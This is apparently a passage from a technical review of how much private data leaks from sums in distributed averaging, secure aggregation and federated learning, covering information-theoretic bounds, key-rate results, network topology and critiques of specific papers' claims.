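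The robustness scores are not quite comparable. With independent noise, the loss stays the same however many nodes are corrupt. With the other two methods, a score of d_i − 1 guarantees only that node i keeps one honest neighbour and so avoids full disclosure. If these two nodes form a separate component once the corrupt nodes are removed, the loss for Gaussian data is 0.5 bit.

In a fully connected network of ten nodes, four of them corrupt, with Gaussian data of variance 1, the two exact methods leak 0.13 bit about each honest node. Independent noise can match this loss with a variance of 5 per node, which gives the output a typical error of 0.71. If nine nodes are corrupt, the exact methods reveal the one honest node's value, while independent noise still leaks 0.13 bit.

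No method can output the exact sum and also protect an honest node's number from n − 1 corrupt nodes, because the corrupt nodes can subtract their own numbers from the sum to get the honest node's. The same is true of any function whose output, together with n − 1 inputs, determines the remaining input.

Li and colleagues give the sum of absolute values as an example of a function without this conflict, since n − 1 corrupt nodes cannot learn the sign of X_i. This protects little, because they still learn its absolute value. The maximum is a better example, because if X_i is smaller than the largest of the corrupt nodes' numbers, they learn only that it is smaller.

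For averages, Li and colleagues recommend independent noise when no other node is trustworthy, and one of the exact methods when accuracy is essential. They suggest combining the two approaches if the unavoidable leakage is too high. Suppose two honest nodes with Gaussian data use cancelling masks, and each also adds independent noise with the same variance as its data. Each node then loses 0.21 bit, compared with 0.5 bit under either protection alone. If one of the two nodes becomes corrupt, the other still loses only 0.5 bit. The added noise makes the average less accurate, as it does when used alone.

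### The simulations

Li and colleagues tested the methods on ten randomly placed nodes with Gaussian data of variance 1. Without noise, all three reached the correct average. With noise, secret sharing and subspace perturbation still did, but the error of the noise method grew with the noise variance.

They then estimated accuracy and privacy loss from 10,000 runs. For independent noise, both fell as the noise grew. For the two exact methods, accuracy stayed at its maximum and the loss settled at the value for the sum over the honest component.

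A comparison of two networks that differed in a single link showed how the network affects privacy loss. When the link was present, the honest nodes formed one component and the loss reached the unavoidable leakage. Removing the link split the honest nodes into two components, and the loss stayed above that level.

The plots confirm the ranking of the methods but do not show losses in bits, because the estimates are divided by I(X_i; X_i), as in the simulations of the maximum and median. For Gaussian data, the closed-form expressions are therefore more informative.

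### Shorter messages

All three methods normally exchange numbers at full precision in every round. *Adaptive Differentially Quantized Subspace Perturbation (ADQSP)* (Li, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the amount of data sent by rounding the messages. After the encrypted exchange of random starting values, each node sends only the change in an auxiliary variable since the previous round, rounded to one of a few levels. The changes shrink as the algorithm converges, so the spacing between levels can shrink with them, down to a chosen minimum.

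In the experiments, each rounded message has four possible values, so it takes 2 bits instead of the 64 for a double-precision number. Only the first exchange needs encryption, as in plain subspace perturbation. The total saving also depends on the number of rounds, which the paper doesn't compare.

If the minimum spacing is zero, the rounding error disappears over time, the average is exact, and the privacy loss is the same as for secret sharing. If it is positive, a rounding error remains in the output but also hides X_i when all the other nodes are corrupt. *Two for the price of one* (2022) had already used rounding errors as protective noise.

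In simulations with 30 nodes, the ADQSP method converged to the exact average when the minimum spacing was zero. Larger random starting values raised the initial error but did not slow convergence. The final error grew as the minimum spacing increased from 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.1.

However, the protection against n − 1 corrupt nodes is weaker than it appears. The theorem for this case shows that the adversary obtains X_i plus a rounding error in every round, but the plot comparing the method with one-off noise uses the error from only one round at a time. If the errors are independent from round to round, the adversary can combine the messages to estimate X_i more precisely. For example, if each message narrows X_i to an interval of width w, the intervals from 99 messages overlap in a stretch only w/50 wide on average. Each doubling of the number of rounds then leaks about one more bit, so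 the nodes should stop soon after reaching the minimum spacing.

### Masks over real numbers

Secret sharing can hide a number perfectly if it comes from a finite set. The nodes convert their data to whole numbers and calculate modulo p, so that counting starts again at 0 after p − 1. If a mask is equally likely to be any of the p values, so is the masked number, whatever the private number is. The ADQSP paper proves that anyone who lacks even one share learns exactly 0 bits about the secret. The modulus p must be larger than the largest possible sum, or the result wraps around.

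Real numbers have no such mask, because no distribution makes all of them equally likely. A masked real number always fits some private values better than others. Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in the Analog Domain*, calculate how much this leaks when one data owner sends shares to several servers for computation. If the data lie between −r and r and the mask is complex Gaussian noise with variance σ², one server learns at most

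log₂(1 + r²/σ²)

bits, whatever the distribution of the data within that range. The usual factor ½ is missing because a complex number has two parts.

For t colluding servers, the formula uses t²r² in place of r². The resulting limit holds for linear computations with t + 1 servers but can be too low for other functions, which need more servers. For example, the scheme uses five servers to compute a quadratic function while protecting against two colluding servers. When the leak is small, two colluding servers that are neighbours in the scheme's circular arrangement learn about 1.8 times the formula's limit.

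The leak also depends on how the scheme constructs the shares. *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication over Complex Numbers* (2022) points out that some servers can learn more than others when shares are real numbers. Suppose server i receives X + α_i·R, where X and R are Gaussian with equal variance. The servers with α_i = 1, 2 and 3 then learn 0.5, 0.16 and 0.08 bit. The paper removes this difference by using complex numbers α_i of equal magnitude. The later *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication* (2025) calculates the noise variance needed to keep the leak within a permitted limit δ.

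In theory, larger masks make the leak as small as desired without affecting the result. In practice, a computer stores only a fixed number of digits, and a large mask leaves few of them for the data. For pixel values up to 255 and a linear computation in double precision, the formulas of Soleymani and colleagues give these limits for a single server:

| Standard deviation of the mask | Highest loss in bits | Largest error in the result |
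|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.6 |

Making the mask ten times as large cuts the leak by a factor of 100 and raises the possible error by a factor of 10. The paper's table labels the last two settings 10¹¹ and 10¹⁸, but the numbers in it fit 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵.

The difference matters for their main experiment, in which they trained a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They report a privacy guarantee calculated for masks of 10¹⁸ and almost the same accuracy as ordinary training. Double-precision numbers of that size are about 128 apart, half the range of a pixel value, so it is hard to see how both results could come from the same setting.

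Soleymani and colleagues use real numbers because whole-number arithmetic can overflow. In their simulation of a competing method that calculates modulo p, accuracy dropped to about 50 percent, no better than guessing, once the training set exceeded 100 images. Multiplication makes numbers grow quickly, but overflow is easy to avoid when nodes only compute a sum. The sum of a thousand 32-bit numbers fits in 42 bits, so for averages, a finite set gives perfect masks with little overhead.

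## How much does a summed update reveal about one user?

Secure aggregation lets a server add up model updates without seeing any single one, using masks that cancel in the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google brought it to federated learning, as Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*. Even perfect masks cannot prevent information from leaking through the sum itself.

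### The guarantee

Let G_i be the update of user i in one round, and let Y_i be the masked version that the user sends. Let S be the sum of all N updates and Z everything the corrupt users hold, including their keys. Elkordy and colleagues write the guarantee as

I(G_1, …, G_N; Y_1, …, Y_N | S, Z) = 0

To a server that already knows the sum and whatever the corrupt users can tell it, the masked messages add nothing about the updates.

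*Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without a server. Three users each hold one bit and want the sum modulo 2, which is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. A trusted party gives users 1 and 2 a random bit each as a key, and gives user 3 the sum of those two keys modulo 2. Each user adds their key to their data bit, modulo 2, and broadcasts the result.

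Suppose the data bits are 1, 0 and 1, and the keys are 1, 1 and 0. The messages are then 0, 1 and 1. The keys add up to 0, so the messages have the same sum as the data. User 1 can work out that the other two data bits differ. It cannot tell which of them is the 1, because user 2's message of 1 could come from a data bit of 0 and a key of 1, or from a data bit of 1 and a key of 0.

The general proof compares the uncertainty in honest users' messages with and without knowledge of their individual updates. Suppose m users are honest and the adversary knows the sum of their updates. For each entry of the update, their m messages then carry at most m − 1 symbols of uncertainty, since the last message follows from the others. If the adversary also knew each update, m − 1 symbols of uncertainty would remain, because the honest users' keys are random apart from having a known sum. Mutual information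 is the difference between these two uncertainties, so it is zero.

Strictly, the equation requires random masks that are as long as the updates and newly generated in every round. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues instead expands short random seeds into long masks, so its protection is only computational, like that of public-key encryption.

### What perfect masks cost

Several recent papers calculate the minimum communication and randomness that the guarantee requires, in symbols per entry of the update. A symbol is one number from a finite set.

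For a star network, in which all users report to one server, Yi and colleagues let the users create the keys themselves. With up to c corrupt users helping the server, the users must generate at least

N(N − 1)/(N − c)

random symbols in total and send each other the same number. The masked updates then take N symbols, one per user, whatever c is. The requirement rises with c because each user's mask combines N pieces of key material, and the adversary knows c of them. The remaining pieces have to be longer to make up for this.

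With 100 users, 50 of them corrupt, the minimum is 198 key symbols in total for each symbol of a user's update. For a model with a million 32-bit weights, each user would generate about 8 megabytes of fresh keys per round, twice the size of its update. The original scheme, which uses one full-length mask for every pair of users, would take 4,950 symbols. The new scheme also works with one shared key per pair, but each key only needs to be 1/25 as long as the update.

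In a layered network, users report to relays, and the relays report to the server. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Communication and Key Rate Region for Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*, consider U relays with V users each. The server may learn only the total, and the relays may learn nothing. Each user and each relay sends one symbol, and the keys must contain at least

max{V + c, min{U + c − 1, UV − 1}}

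independent random symbols. The first term comes from a relay, which sees V masked messages and may know the keys of c corrupt users. The second comes from the server, which sees only U sums and is entitled to their total.

The task becomes impossible when c reaches (U − 1)V, because a relay could then collude with every user outside its cluster. It could use their keys to work out the sum of the keys inside the cluster, and hence the sum of the cluster's updates.

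*Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (2025), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, shows that in a peer-to-peer network where every user can broadcast to all others, each user must send one symbol and hold one key symbol. The message must carry all the information in the user's update, or the others could not compute the sum. All keys together must contain N − 1 independent symbols. These results hold for up to N − 3 users colluding with a curious one. With more colluders, at most one honest user remains, and the others can work out that user's update from the sum.

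The table compares the three for 100 users. The layered network has ten relays.

| Network | Symbols sent during aggregation | Key symbols, no corrupt users | Key symbols, 50 corrupt users | Source of the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 100 | 99 | 198 | the users |
| Layered | 110 | 10 | 60 | a trusted party |
| Peer-to-peer | 100 broadcasts | 99 | 99 | a trusted party |

The key columns can't be compared fairly, because a trusted party can hand out matching keys that users would otherwise have to build from their own randomness. The layered network's low figures also depend on the assumption that the server and the relays do not combine the information they receive. Each peer-to-peer user would have to send 99 copies of its message if there were no broadcast channel.

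Two variants relax the peer-to-peer setting. According to *Optimal Key Rates for Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion* (2025), the total is at most N − 1 and can be lower if only some users need protection, or if they need it only against certain coalitions. In *The Capacity of Collusion-Resilient Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Groupwise Keys* (2025), groups of users share keys. One corrupt member exposes a group's key, so the scheme tolerates fewer corrupt users when groups are larger.

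### The leak from one sum

Elkordy and colleagues ask how much the server learns about one user from the summed updates alone. Their main idea is that the other users' updates act as noise.

In each round, user i draws a batch of B records and computes G_i, the average of their gradients. The gradient has one entry for every weight in the model, but the entries may not all vary independently. The number of independent directions in which a single record's gradient varies is d*, the rank of its covariance matrix. The derivation keeps only d* coordinates, which determine the rest. It also treats the earlier sums as known, so the current weights are fixed.

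Write S_N for the sum of N updates. The earlier formula for the leak from a sum also applies to vectors of continuous values:

I(G_i; S_N) = h(S_N) − h(S_(N−1))

The two sums have different variances, which makes their entropies hard to compare. Dividing a sum of M updates by √M gives a vector F_M whose covariance is the same for every M. This rescaling changes the differential entropy by (d*/2) log₂ M, and therefore

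I(G_i; S_N) = (d*/2) log₂(N/(N − 1)) + h(F_N) − h(F_(N−1))

If the gradients are Gaussian, F_N and F_(N−1) have the same distribution, so their entropies cancel. This leaves the formula for sums of Gaussian numbers, multiplied by d*, the number of directions.

For other distributions, the difference between the two entropies needs a limit. The entropy of F_N is at most that of a Gaussian vector with the same covariance. The entropy of F_(N−1) could be lower, but F_(N−1) combines (N − 1)B independent record gradients, and the central limit theorem makes such a sum nearly Gaussian. An entropic version of the theorem, due to Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze, limits the shortfall in each direction to a constant C divided by the number of terms. This gives the bound for one round:

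I(G_i; S_N) ≤ (d*/2) log₂(N/(N − 1)) + C·d*/((N − 1)B)

The published proof leaves out h(F_(N−1)) in one line but restores it further on, so the slip does not affect the result.

For T rounds, the chain rule splits the total loss into the information that each new sum adds to the earlier ones:

I(X_i; S(1), …, S(T)) = Σ_t I(X_i; S(t) | S(1), …, S(t − 1))

Elkordy and colleagues use the data processing inequality to show that each term is at most the information leaked about that round's update. The total over T rounds is therefore at most T times the bound for one round.

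### A worked example

Suppose the gradient varies in d* = 1,000 directions and N = 20 users take part. The Gaussian term is then 500 · log₂(20/19), or about 37 bits per round and 3,700 bits over 100 rounds.

| Users | Gaussian term per round, in bits | Over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 76 | 7,600 |
| 20 | 37 | 3,700 |
| 100 | 7.25 | 725 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 72 |

If 37 bits are spread evenly over 1,000 directions, they reduce an attacker's typical error in each direction by only about 2.5 percent, but all 37 bits could instead concern a single record.

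The correction term is harder to evaluate because the theorem gives no value for C, which depends on how heavy the tails of the gradient distribution are. With batches of 32 records, the correction in this example is 1.6·C bits, which hardly matters if C is 1 but is more than four times the Gaussian term if C is 100. The theorem shows how the leak scales with the number of users, but it does not give a guarantee in bits unless someone also bounds C.

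Batch size appears only in the correction term. Averaging over more records reduces the variation in a user's own update and in the other users' updates that hide it, so the Gaussian term does not change. A larger model raises the bound only if it also raises d*. Elkordy and colleagues expect d* to grow more slowly than the number of weights in models with far more weights than they need.

### What the theorem assumes

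The first assumption is that all users draw their data independently from the same distribution. Without it, the other users' updates hide the data of an unusual user less well. For example, if one user's gradient has ten times the variance of everyone else's, the sum of 20 updates leaks 0.31 bit about it in each direction instead of 0.037. Elkordy and colleagues note that the central limit theorem also applies to users with different distributions, but the bound then depends on the moments of all N distributions.

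The second assumption is that the gradient's coordinates are independent after whitening, a linear transformation that makes them uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Gaussian vectors satisfy this assumption, but other vectors may not, because uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other. An alternative version of the theorem instead requires the density to fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's in every direction, and gives a bound of the same form with different constants.

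Elkordy and colleagues justify the independence assumption with models of gradient noise that apply only to smooth loss functions. They acknowledge that this excludes networks with max-pooling or ReLU activations. ReLU, which is common in image models, outputs zero for every negative input. When a ReLU neuron is inactive for a record, the gradients of all its input weights are zero at once, so these entries are not independent. The group ran experiments on ReLU networks, but the theorem does not cover those results.

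The proof's third assumption, that users' updates are independent given all earlier sums, matters more for long training runs. It is reasonable if every round uses new data. If users reuse the same records, knowing the earlier sums makes their updates dependent, just as knowing the sum of two coin flips makes the flips dependent.

Summed updates can reveal users' exact data, as a small example shows. Two users each hold one record, a random number x with the target value 1, and they train a model that predicts w·x. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each record is w·x² − x. The server sees the sum of the two gradients at two different values of w, which gives it two equations that it can solve for the sum of the numbers and the sum of their squares. If the sums are 7 and 29, the numbers must be 2 and 5, though the server can't tell which user holds which.

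With continuous data, the privacy loss is infinite after two rounds, while the formula gives 1 bit plus a finite correction. More users and larger datasets add unknowns, but a model with many weights also adds many equations per round. The multi-round bound is safe for a single pass over the data, but it does not cover drawing batches from a fixed local dataset, which is the usual practice and the one Elkordy and colleagues describe in their setup.

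### Corrupt, missing and sampled users

Only honest users' updates help hide an individual's update, so when some users are corrupt, the bound applies with N replaced by the number of honest users. If ten of the 20 users in the example are corrupt, the Gaussian term rises from 37 to 76 bits per round. If only two are honest, it rises to 500 bits. The guarantees of many protocols hold only while at most half of the users are corrupt.

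Users who drop out add nothing to the sum, so they don't help hide anyone else's update, and we subtract them from N in the same way. Their masks also no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues have users secret-share their keys in advance, so that the remaining users can reconstruct the missing ones.

Large systems often pick K of the N users at random in each round. The bound for one round then uses K in place of N, and user i's total is that bound times T_i, the number of rounds user i joins. Elkordy and colleagues print T_i = K/N, but that is the chance of being picked in one round, and the expected number of rounds joined over T rounds is TK/N.

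Sampling users hardly changes the total leakage per user, because each user takes part in fewer rounds but is hidden among fewer others in each. With 1,000 users, 100 rounds and d* = 1,000 again, the Gaussian terms add up to 72 bits if everyone takes part every time. If the server picks 20 users per round, each user takes part twice on average and leaks 37 bits each time, for a total of 74 bits.

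### The worst case

Elkordy and colleagues describe a case in which summing gives no worst-case protection. Three of four users have updates that are zero in the last quarter of their entries, while the fourth user's update is not. The last quarter of the sum therefore exactly equals the last quarter of the fourth user's update.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* examines what would rule out such cases. It keeps the data fixed, as differential privacy requires, so the only randomness comes from how users sample their records. This is much less randomness than in the analysis by Elkordy and colleagues, where the other users' data is also uncertain.

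The paper first derives a necessary condition for a useful privacy guarantee. If one user replaces a record, the new record's gradient must equal a weighted sum of gradients that all users could already have produced (that is, it must lie in their span). Otherwise, whenever the user samples the new record, the summed update contains a component that was impossible before, so the server can be certain that the data changed. No finite ε covers this event, so δ must be at least the chance of sampling the record. For a batch of 32 from 1,000 records, that chance is 3.2 percent, which is far too high a δ for a useful guarantee.

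Ordinary batch sampling fails even when the span condition holds, because a finite dataset can produce only finitely many batch sums, and a new record will usually produce sums that were not possible before. The paper therefore uses a different kind of sampling, in which each user gives its D records random Gaussian weights. The sum is then Gaussian, and the guarantee depends on its covariance.

Let λ_i be the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of user i's gradients, which measures the noise in the direction where the user contributes least. If users clip every gradient to a length of at most L, the theorem requires each λ_i to be positive and

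λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_N > L²/D

The bound on ε falls as the left side grows, so additional users help, but only if they contribute noise in every direction.

Large neural networks cannot meet this requirement. A covariance matrix built from D gradients has rank at most D, so every user would need at least as many records as the model has weights. The image network used by Elkordy and colleagues has 82,554 weights, but each of their 50 users has 1,000 images, and even all 50,000 images together could not provide noise in every direction.

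A weaker version of the theorem needs noise only within a smaller subspace that contains all possible gradients. Gradients of large networks tend to concentrate in such a subspace during training, but checking that none falls outside it would require access to individual gradients, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

To supply the missing noise, each user in the paper's water-filling method computes its own covariance matrix and adds Gaussian noise only in directions where the variance is below a chosen level. The method works with Gaussian weights but gives no guarantee with ordinary batches. On handwritten digits with 50 users, it produced more accurate models than ordinary batches with equal noise in all directions. Using all records in every step, with equal noise, produced even more accurate models and avoided the intensive matrix computation.

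### Splitting the update among aggregators

Summing hides an update among others. *ERIS* (Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much of each update any one party receives. Every user splits its update into A separate shards and sends each to a different aggregator. Some of the users act as these aggregators. Each aggregator averages the shards it receives and returns its part of the new model. Together, these parts form the same model that a central server would have computed.

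Let n be the number of weights, and let p be the fraction of entries left after optional compression. The privacy loss to one aggregator over T rounds is at most

n·T·(p/A)·C_max

where C_max is the most that one entry can reveal about the user's data, given everything the aggregator has already seen. The proof is the chain rule applied entry by entry. Each aggregator must keep the same entries throughout training, since otherwise it would gradually see all of them.

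The formula is of little use without a value for C_max. For continuous data and exact gradients, C_max is generally infinite. For entries stored as 32-bit numbers, it is at most 32 bits. At 32 bits, the limit for a network of 62,000 weights, with 50 aggregators and no compression, is about 40,000 bits per round. That is the entropy of 70 images of handwritten digits, by Elkordy and colleagues' estimate.

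The factor 1/A lowers this upper limit, but the actual leak need not shrink with it. The earlier attack on a fully connected first layer, which recovers a single record by dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient, can still work on a shard. Suppose there are two aggregators, entries are assigned to them at random, and 20 neurons are active. Each aggregator has the bias gradient for about ten of these neurons, and from each of the ten it can recover a random half of the inputs. The ten neurons together miss only about one input in a thousand.

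In the experiments, reconstruction attacks on half of an update produced only badly distorted images, but a failed attack does not show that the information is absent. The results for membership inference were more favourable. When ten users fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion weights to summarise news articles, ERIS cut the attack's accuracy from 98 to 71 percent without reducing the quality of the summaries. An attacker who saw only the final model still reached 61 percent. The reduction was smaller for an image classifier with 50 aggregators, from 68 to 63 percent.

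Aggregators that collude can combine their shards, and the bound grows with the number that collude. Fenoglio and colleagues also point out that ERIS offers no differential privacy for individual records. Secure aggregation can run separately within each shard, so that an aggregator sees only sums. Even then, sharding may not reduce the Gaussian term. With 50 shards of 1,240 entries and a gradient that varies in only 1,000 directions, one shard can contain as much information as the full sum.

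### Sums over chosen subsets

Secure aggregation also makes it hard to hold individual users responsible. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) considers a publisher who licenses watermarked documents to some institutions and wants to know which users trained on them without permission. Testing the finished model can detect the watermark but cannot identify those users. To identify them, FedAttr has the server request sums over many different subsets of users.

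To estimate user i's update, the server averages q sums that each cover user i and k random others. It then subtracts the average of q sums that each cover only k random others. The other users' updates cancel on average, so the estimate is correct apart from random error. The publisher adds the estimate to the current model and checks whether the watermark signal gets stronger. In the main experiment, ten users fine-tuned a language model with three billion weights for five rounds. FedAttr identified all three users with watermarked data and flagged nobody else.

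The privacy bound adapts the theorem of Elkordy and colleagues. The leak from one estimate in one round is at most

(d*/2) log₂(1 + 1/k′) + C·d*/k′, with k′ = k(1 − k/(N − 1))/q

The paper summarises this as a leak on the order of d*/k, which is less reassuring once the other factors in k′ are included. The experiment used N = 10 and k = q = 5, so k′ is only 0.44. For d* = 1,000, the Gaussian term is 850 bits per round, compared with 76 bits for the sum of all ten updates. Averaging more sums makes the estimate more accurate but also removes the noise that protects the user.

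The bound also covers only one estimate at a time, while the server sees every sum it requested. Suppose three users hold the numbers 2, 5 and 11, and the server learns the pairwise sums 7, 13 and 16. Adding the first two sums, subtracting the third and halving the result gives 2, the first user's number. Requiring every sum to cover at least two users does not prevent this.

In the FedAttr experiment, the server requested 100 sums per round over ten updates. Ten independent sums are enough to solve for every update exactly, and 100 random subsets almost certainly provide them. The publisher receives ten estimates per round and can usually recover every update too if it knows which subsets the server used. The privacy loss from each estimate has a finite bound, but for continuous data the loss from all ten together is infinite. The protocol must therefore restrict which combinations of sums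 it releases about the same updates, in addition to setting a minimum group size.

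## How does the shape of a peer-to-peer network change the leak?

With secure aggregation, a corrupt server learns one sum over all users. In a peer-to-peer network, corrupt nodes may learn several smaller sums, depending on where they are in the network.

Suppose six nodes are computing the sum of their private numbers. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 hold 2, 5 and 11, and each is linked to the other two. Node 4 holds 4 and is linked to nodes 3 and 5. Node 5 holds 7 and is also linked to node 6, which holds 1. The sum is 30.

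If node 4 is corrupt, it can subtract its own number from the total and find that the other nodes' numbers add up to 26. It is the only connection between nodes 1 to 3 and nodes 5 and 6, so everything either group contributes to the total passes through it. It can therefore also work out that the first group's numbers add up to 18 and the second group's to 8.

| Corrupt node | Honest components | Sums the adversary learns |
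|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 28 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 25 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 4, 5, 6 | 7 and 12 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6 | 18 and 8 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 22 and 1 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 29 |

According to a theorem in *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning*, any protocol that gives all nodes the exact sum also reveals the sum over each honest component, whatever the network's shape. An honest component is a connected group of nodes that remains when the corrupt nodes are removed. Li and colleagues had already found that cancelling noise leaks these sums.

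### Simulating one side of the network

The proof considers two honest components, L and R. No link joins them, so they can communicate only through corrupt nodes. The adversary knows the total, the corrupt nodes' data and random numbers, and every message that L and R exchanged with corrupt nodes. It does not see the messages within L or R.

The adversary then simulates R by picking data and random numbers for its nodes and running their part of the protocol on the messages R received in the real run. If the simulated nodes send a message that differs from the recorded one, the adversary starts again with other choices. The true data and random numbers would reproduce the recorded messages, so the search eventually succeeds.

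The data the adversary finds for R may not be the true data, but with either set of data, all nodes outside R would receive the same messages and therefore report the same total. Since the protocol always gives the correct total, the two sets must have the same sum. The adversary subtracts this sum and the corrupt nodes' own numbers from the total, which leaves the sum over L.

In the example, node 4 might find that the values 3 and 5 fit the messages from nodes 5 and 6 just as well as the true values, 7 and 1. It cannot tell which pair is right, but every pair that fits adds up to 8.

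The search may take far too long in practice, but the leak still counts toward the mutual information, as in the earlier replay argument. In that argument, the eavesdropper could test each node separately, but here the adversary can test only a component as a whole.

Kreitz, Dam and Wikström had already pointed out the underlying result in *Practical Private Information Aggregation in Large Networks* (2012), that no protocol can keep a sum private, in the information-theoretic sense, if the corrupt nodes separate the network. They relied on Beimel's *On private computation in incomplete networks* (2007), which examines which functions parties can compute privately when some of them have no direct link.

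### The loss for a component of m nodes

Let the private numbers be independent, with the same variance. Only the sum over node i's own component depends on X_i, so the other sums and the corrupt nodes' data add nothing to its loss. For Gaussian data, the earlier formula for a sum therefore applies, with the size of the component in place of the number of participants:

I(X_i; component sum) = ½ log₂(m/(m − 1))

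The loss is 0.5 bit for m = 2, 0.29 for m = 3 and about 0.08 for m = 10. For m = 1, the sum is the private number itself, so the loss is unlimited.

If node 4 is corrupt in the example, nodes 5 and 6 lose 0.5 bit each and nodes 1 to 3 lose 0.29 bit each. If the five honest nodes formed a single component, each would lose only 0.16 bit. The formula does not include the size of the whole network, so a node in a network of a thousand still loses 0.5 bit if the corrupt nodes leave it in a component with only one other honest node.

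The formula is exact for Gaussian data and approximate for other distributions. The approximation improves quickly as m grows because sums of independent numbers become nearly Gaussian. For uniform data, the leak is 0.72 bit in groups of two, where the formula gives 0.5, and 0.32 bit in groups of three, where the formula gives 0.29. The paper also gives a simpler approximation, 1/(2(m − 1)) nats, which is accurate only for large components. For Gaussian data with m = 2, it gives 0.72 bit, but the true value is 0.5.

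### How many links a network needs

A vertex cut is a set of nodes whose removal splits the rest of the network. If the corrupt nodes do not form one, a protocol can prevent them from learning more than the sum of all honest nodes' numbers. Kreitz and colleagues do this by adding masks that cancel out in the sum, which takes one more round than an unprotected sum.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy in Distributed Average Consensus* (Gupta, Katz and Chopra, 2018) expresses the condition in terms of connectivity. If removing t or fewer nodes cannot disconnect the network, then any t corrupt nodes learn only the honest nodes' sum. The masks come from a finite set, so the guarantee holds for every distribution of the data. *Statistical Privacy in Distributed Average Consensus on Bounded Real Inputs* (2019) obtains a similar result for real numbers in a limited range. If removing the corrupt nodes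 disconnects the network, each connected group of honest nodes still reveals only its sum, so the lower bound can be reached.

In the six-node network, nodes 3, 4 and 5 are each a vertex cut. Adding one link between nodes 2 and 6 would keep the other five nodes connected whichever node was corrupt, and each of the five would lose 0.16 bit.

A network can withstand any t corrupt nodes only if every node has at least t + 1 links, since otherwise the adversary could corrupt all of a node's neighbors. A network of n nodes therefore needs at least n(t + 1)/2 links. For 1,000 nodes and t = 10, this is 5,500 links, compared with 499,500 if every pair of nodes were linked.

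### Keys between distant nodes

The theorem is stated for any protocol, but its proof works only if the two sides share no secret random numbers. Suppose nodes 1 and 6 agreed on the secret key 40 before training, and all nodes calculate modulo 100. Node 1 adds the key to its number and node 6 subtracts it. Corrupt node 4 sees a sum of 58 from the first group and 68 from the second. With its own 4, these give 130, which is 30 modulo 100, the correct total.

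Node 4 can still simulate the second group, but it may find data that sum to 20 and a key of 52, which also produce 68. It would then conclude that the first group holds 6 instead of 18. The simulation uses a key of 52 on one side and 40 on the other, which cannot happen in a real run, so the protocol's correctness no longer guarantees that the simulated sum is right.

Secure aggregation in a star network depends on this exception. Each user is linked only to the server, so removing a corrupt server leaves every user as an isolated component. Shared keys can limit the server to learning the sum of the updates, where it would otherwise learn each one.

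These keys lower the mutual information only if users hold them in advance. Keys that users create by exchanging public keys through the server give only computational protection.

Zhao and Sun (2022), in *Secure Summation*, study a star network in which groups of users hold independent keys. They draw a second network that links users who share a key, then remove the users who collude with the server and every key those users know. The server can be limited to learning only the sum if and only if the remaining users are still connected in this second network.

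In one example, users 1, 2 and 4 share a key, users 2 and 3 share another, and users 3 and 4 share a third. If user 4 colludes, only the key shared by users 2 and 3 remains secret. User 1 then shares no secret key with users 2 or 3, so no protocol can give the required protection. If user 3 colludes instead, users 1, 2 and 4 still share a secret key, and a secure sum is possible.

The same idea corrects the theorem for peer-to-peer networks. Two honest nodes belong to the same component if a chain of links or secret keys joins them through other honest nodes. With this definition, the simulation argument applies again, because separate components share neither a link nor a secret.

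Some protocols use such keys by design. In *Optimal Communication Rate of Secure Aggregation over Ring Networks with Pairwise Keys* (2026), each user in a ring learns only the sum of its two neighbours' inputs. In a ring of five or more users, these neighbours have no direct link, so they mask their inputs with a key they already share. Each user sends two bits per bit of data, one masked for each neighbour's sum.

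*Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation over Regular Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to one symbol per symbol of data by having a trusted party prepare all the keys together. For a ring of any size, the keys need only two independent random symbols in total. The guarantee covers any single curious user but does not extend to users who collude. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2026) lists how network shape affects resistance to collusion as an open problem.

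Without keys agreed in advance, honest nodes have to protect each other through messages over their private links. Sun (2026), in *The Capacity of Interactive Secure Summation*, calculates the minimum traffic when every pair of K parties has such a link, one party is to learn the sum, and up to T parties collude. For T up to K − 2, the parties must send at least

K(K − 1)/(K − T)

symbols in total for each symbol of the sum. For 100 parties, this is 198 symbols if 50 collude and 4,950 if 98 collude. The second figure amounts to one symbol per pair of parties. When only two parties are honest, only a message between them can hide their numbers, and any pair might be the honest one. With suitable keys prepared in advance, 99 symbols are enough in both cases.

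### Even links and hubs

Networks with the same number of links can differ greatly in how easily removing nodes disconnects them. Two networks with ten nodes and 15 links each illustrate this. In the first, the Petersen graph, every node has three links, and removing any two nodes leaves the rest connected. In the second, hub A has links to all nine other nodes, and hub B has links to A and six others. The table shows what remains of each network when the adversary picks the most damaging nodes.

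| Corrupt nodes | Petersen graph | Network with two hubs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one component of 9 | one component of 7 and two isolated nodes |
| 2 | one component of 8 | eight isolated nodes |
| 3 | one component of 6 and one isolated node | seven isolated nodes |

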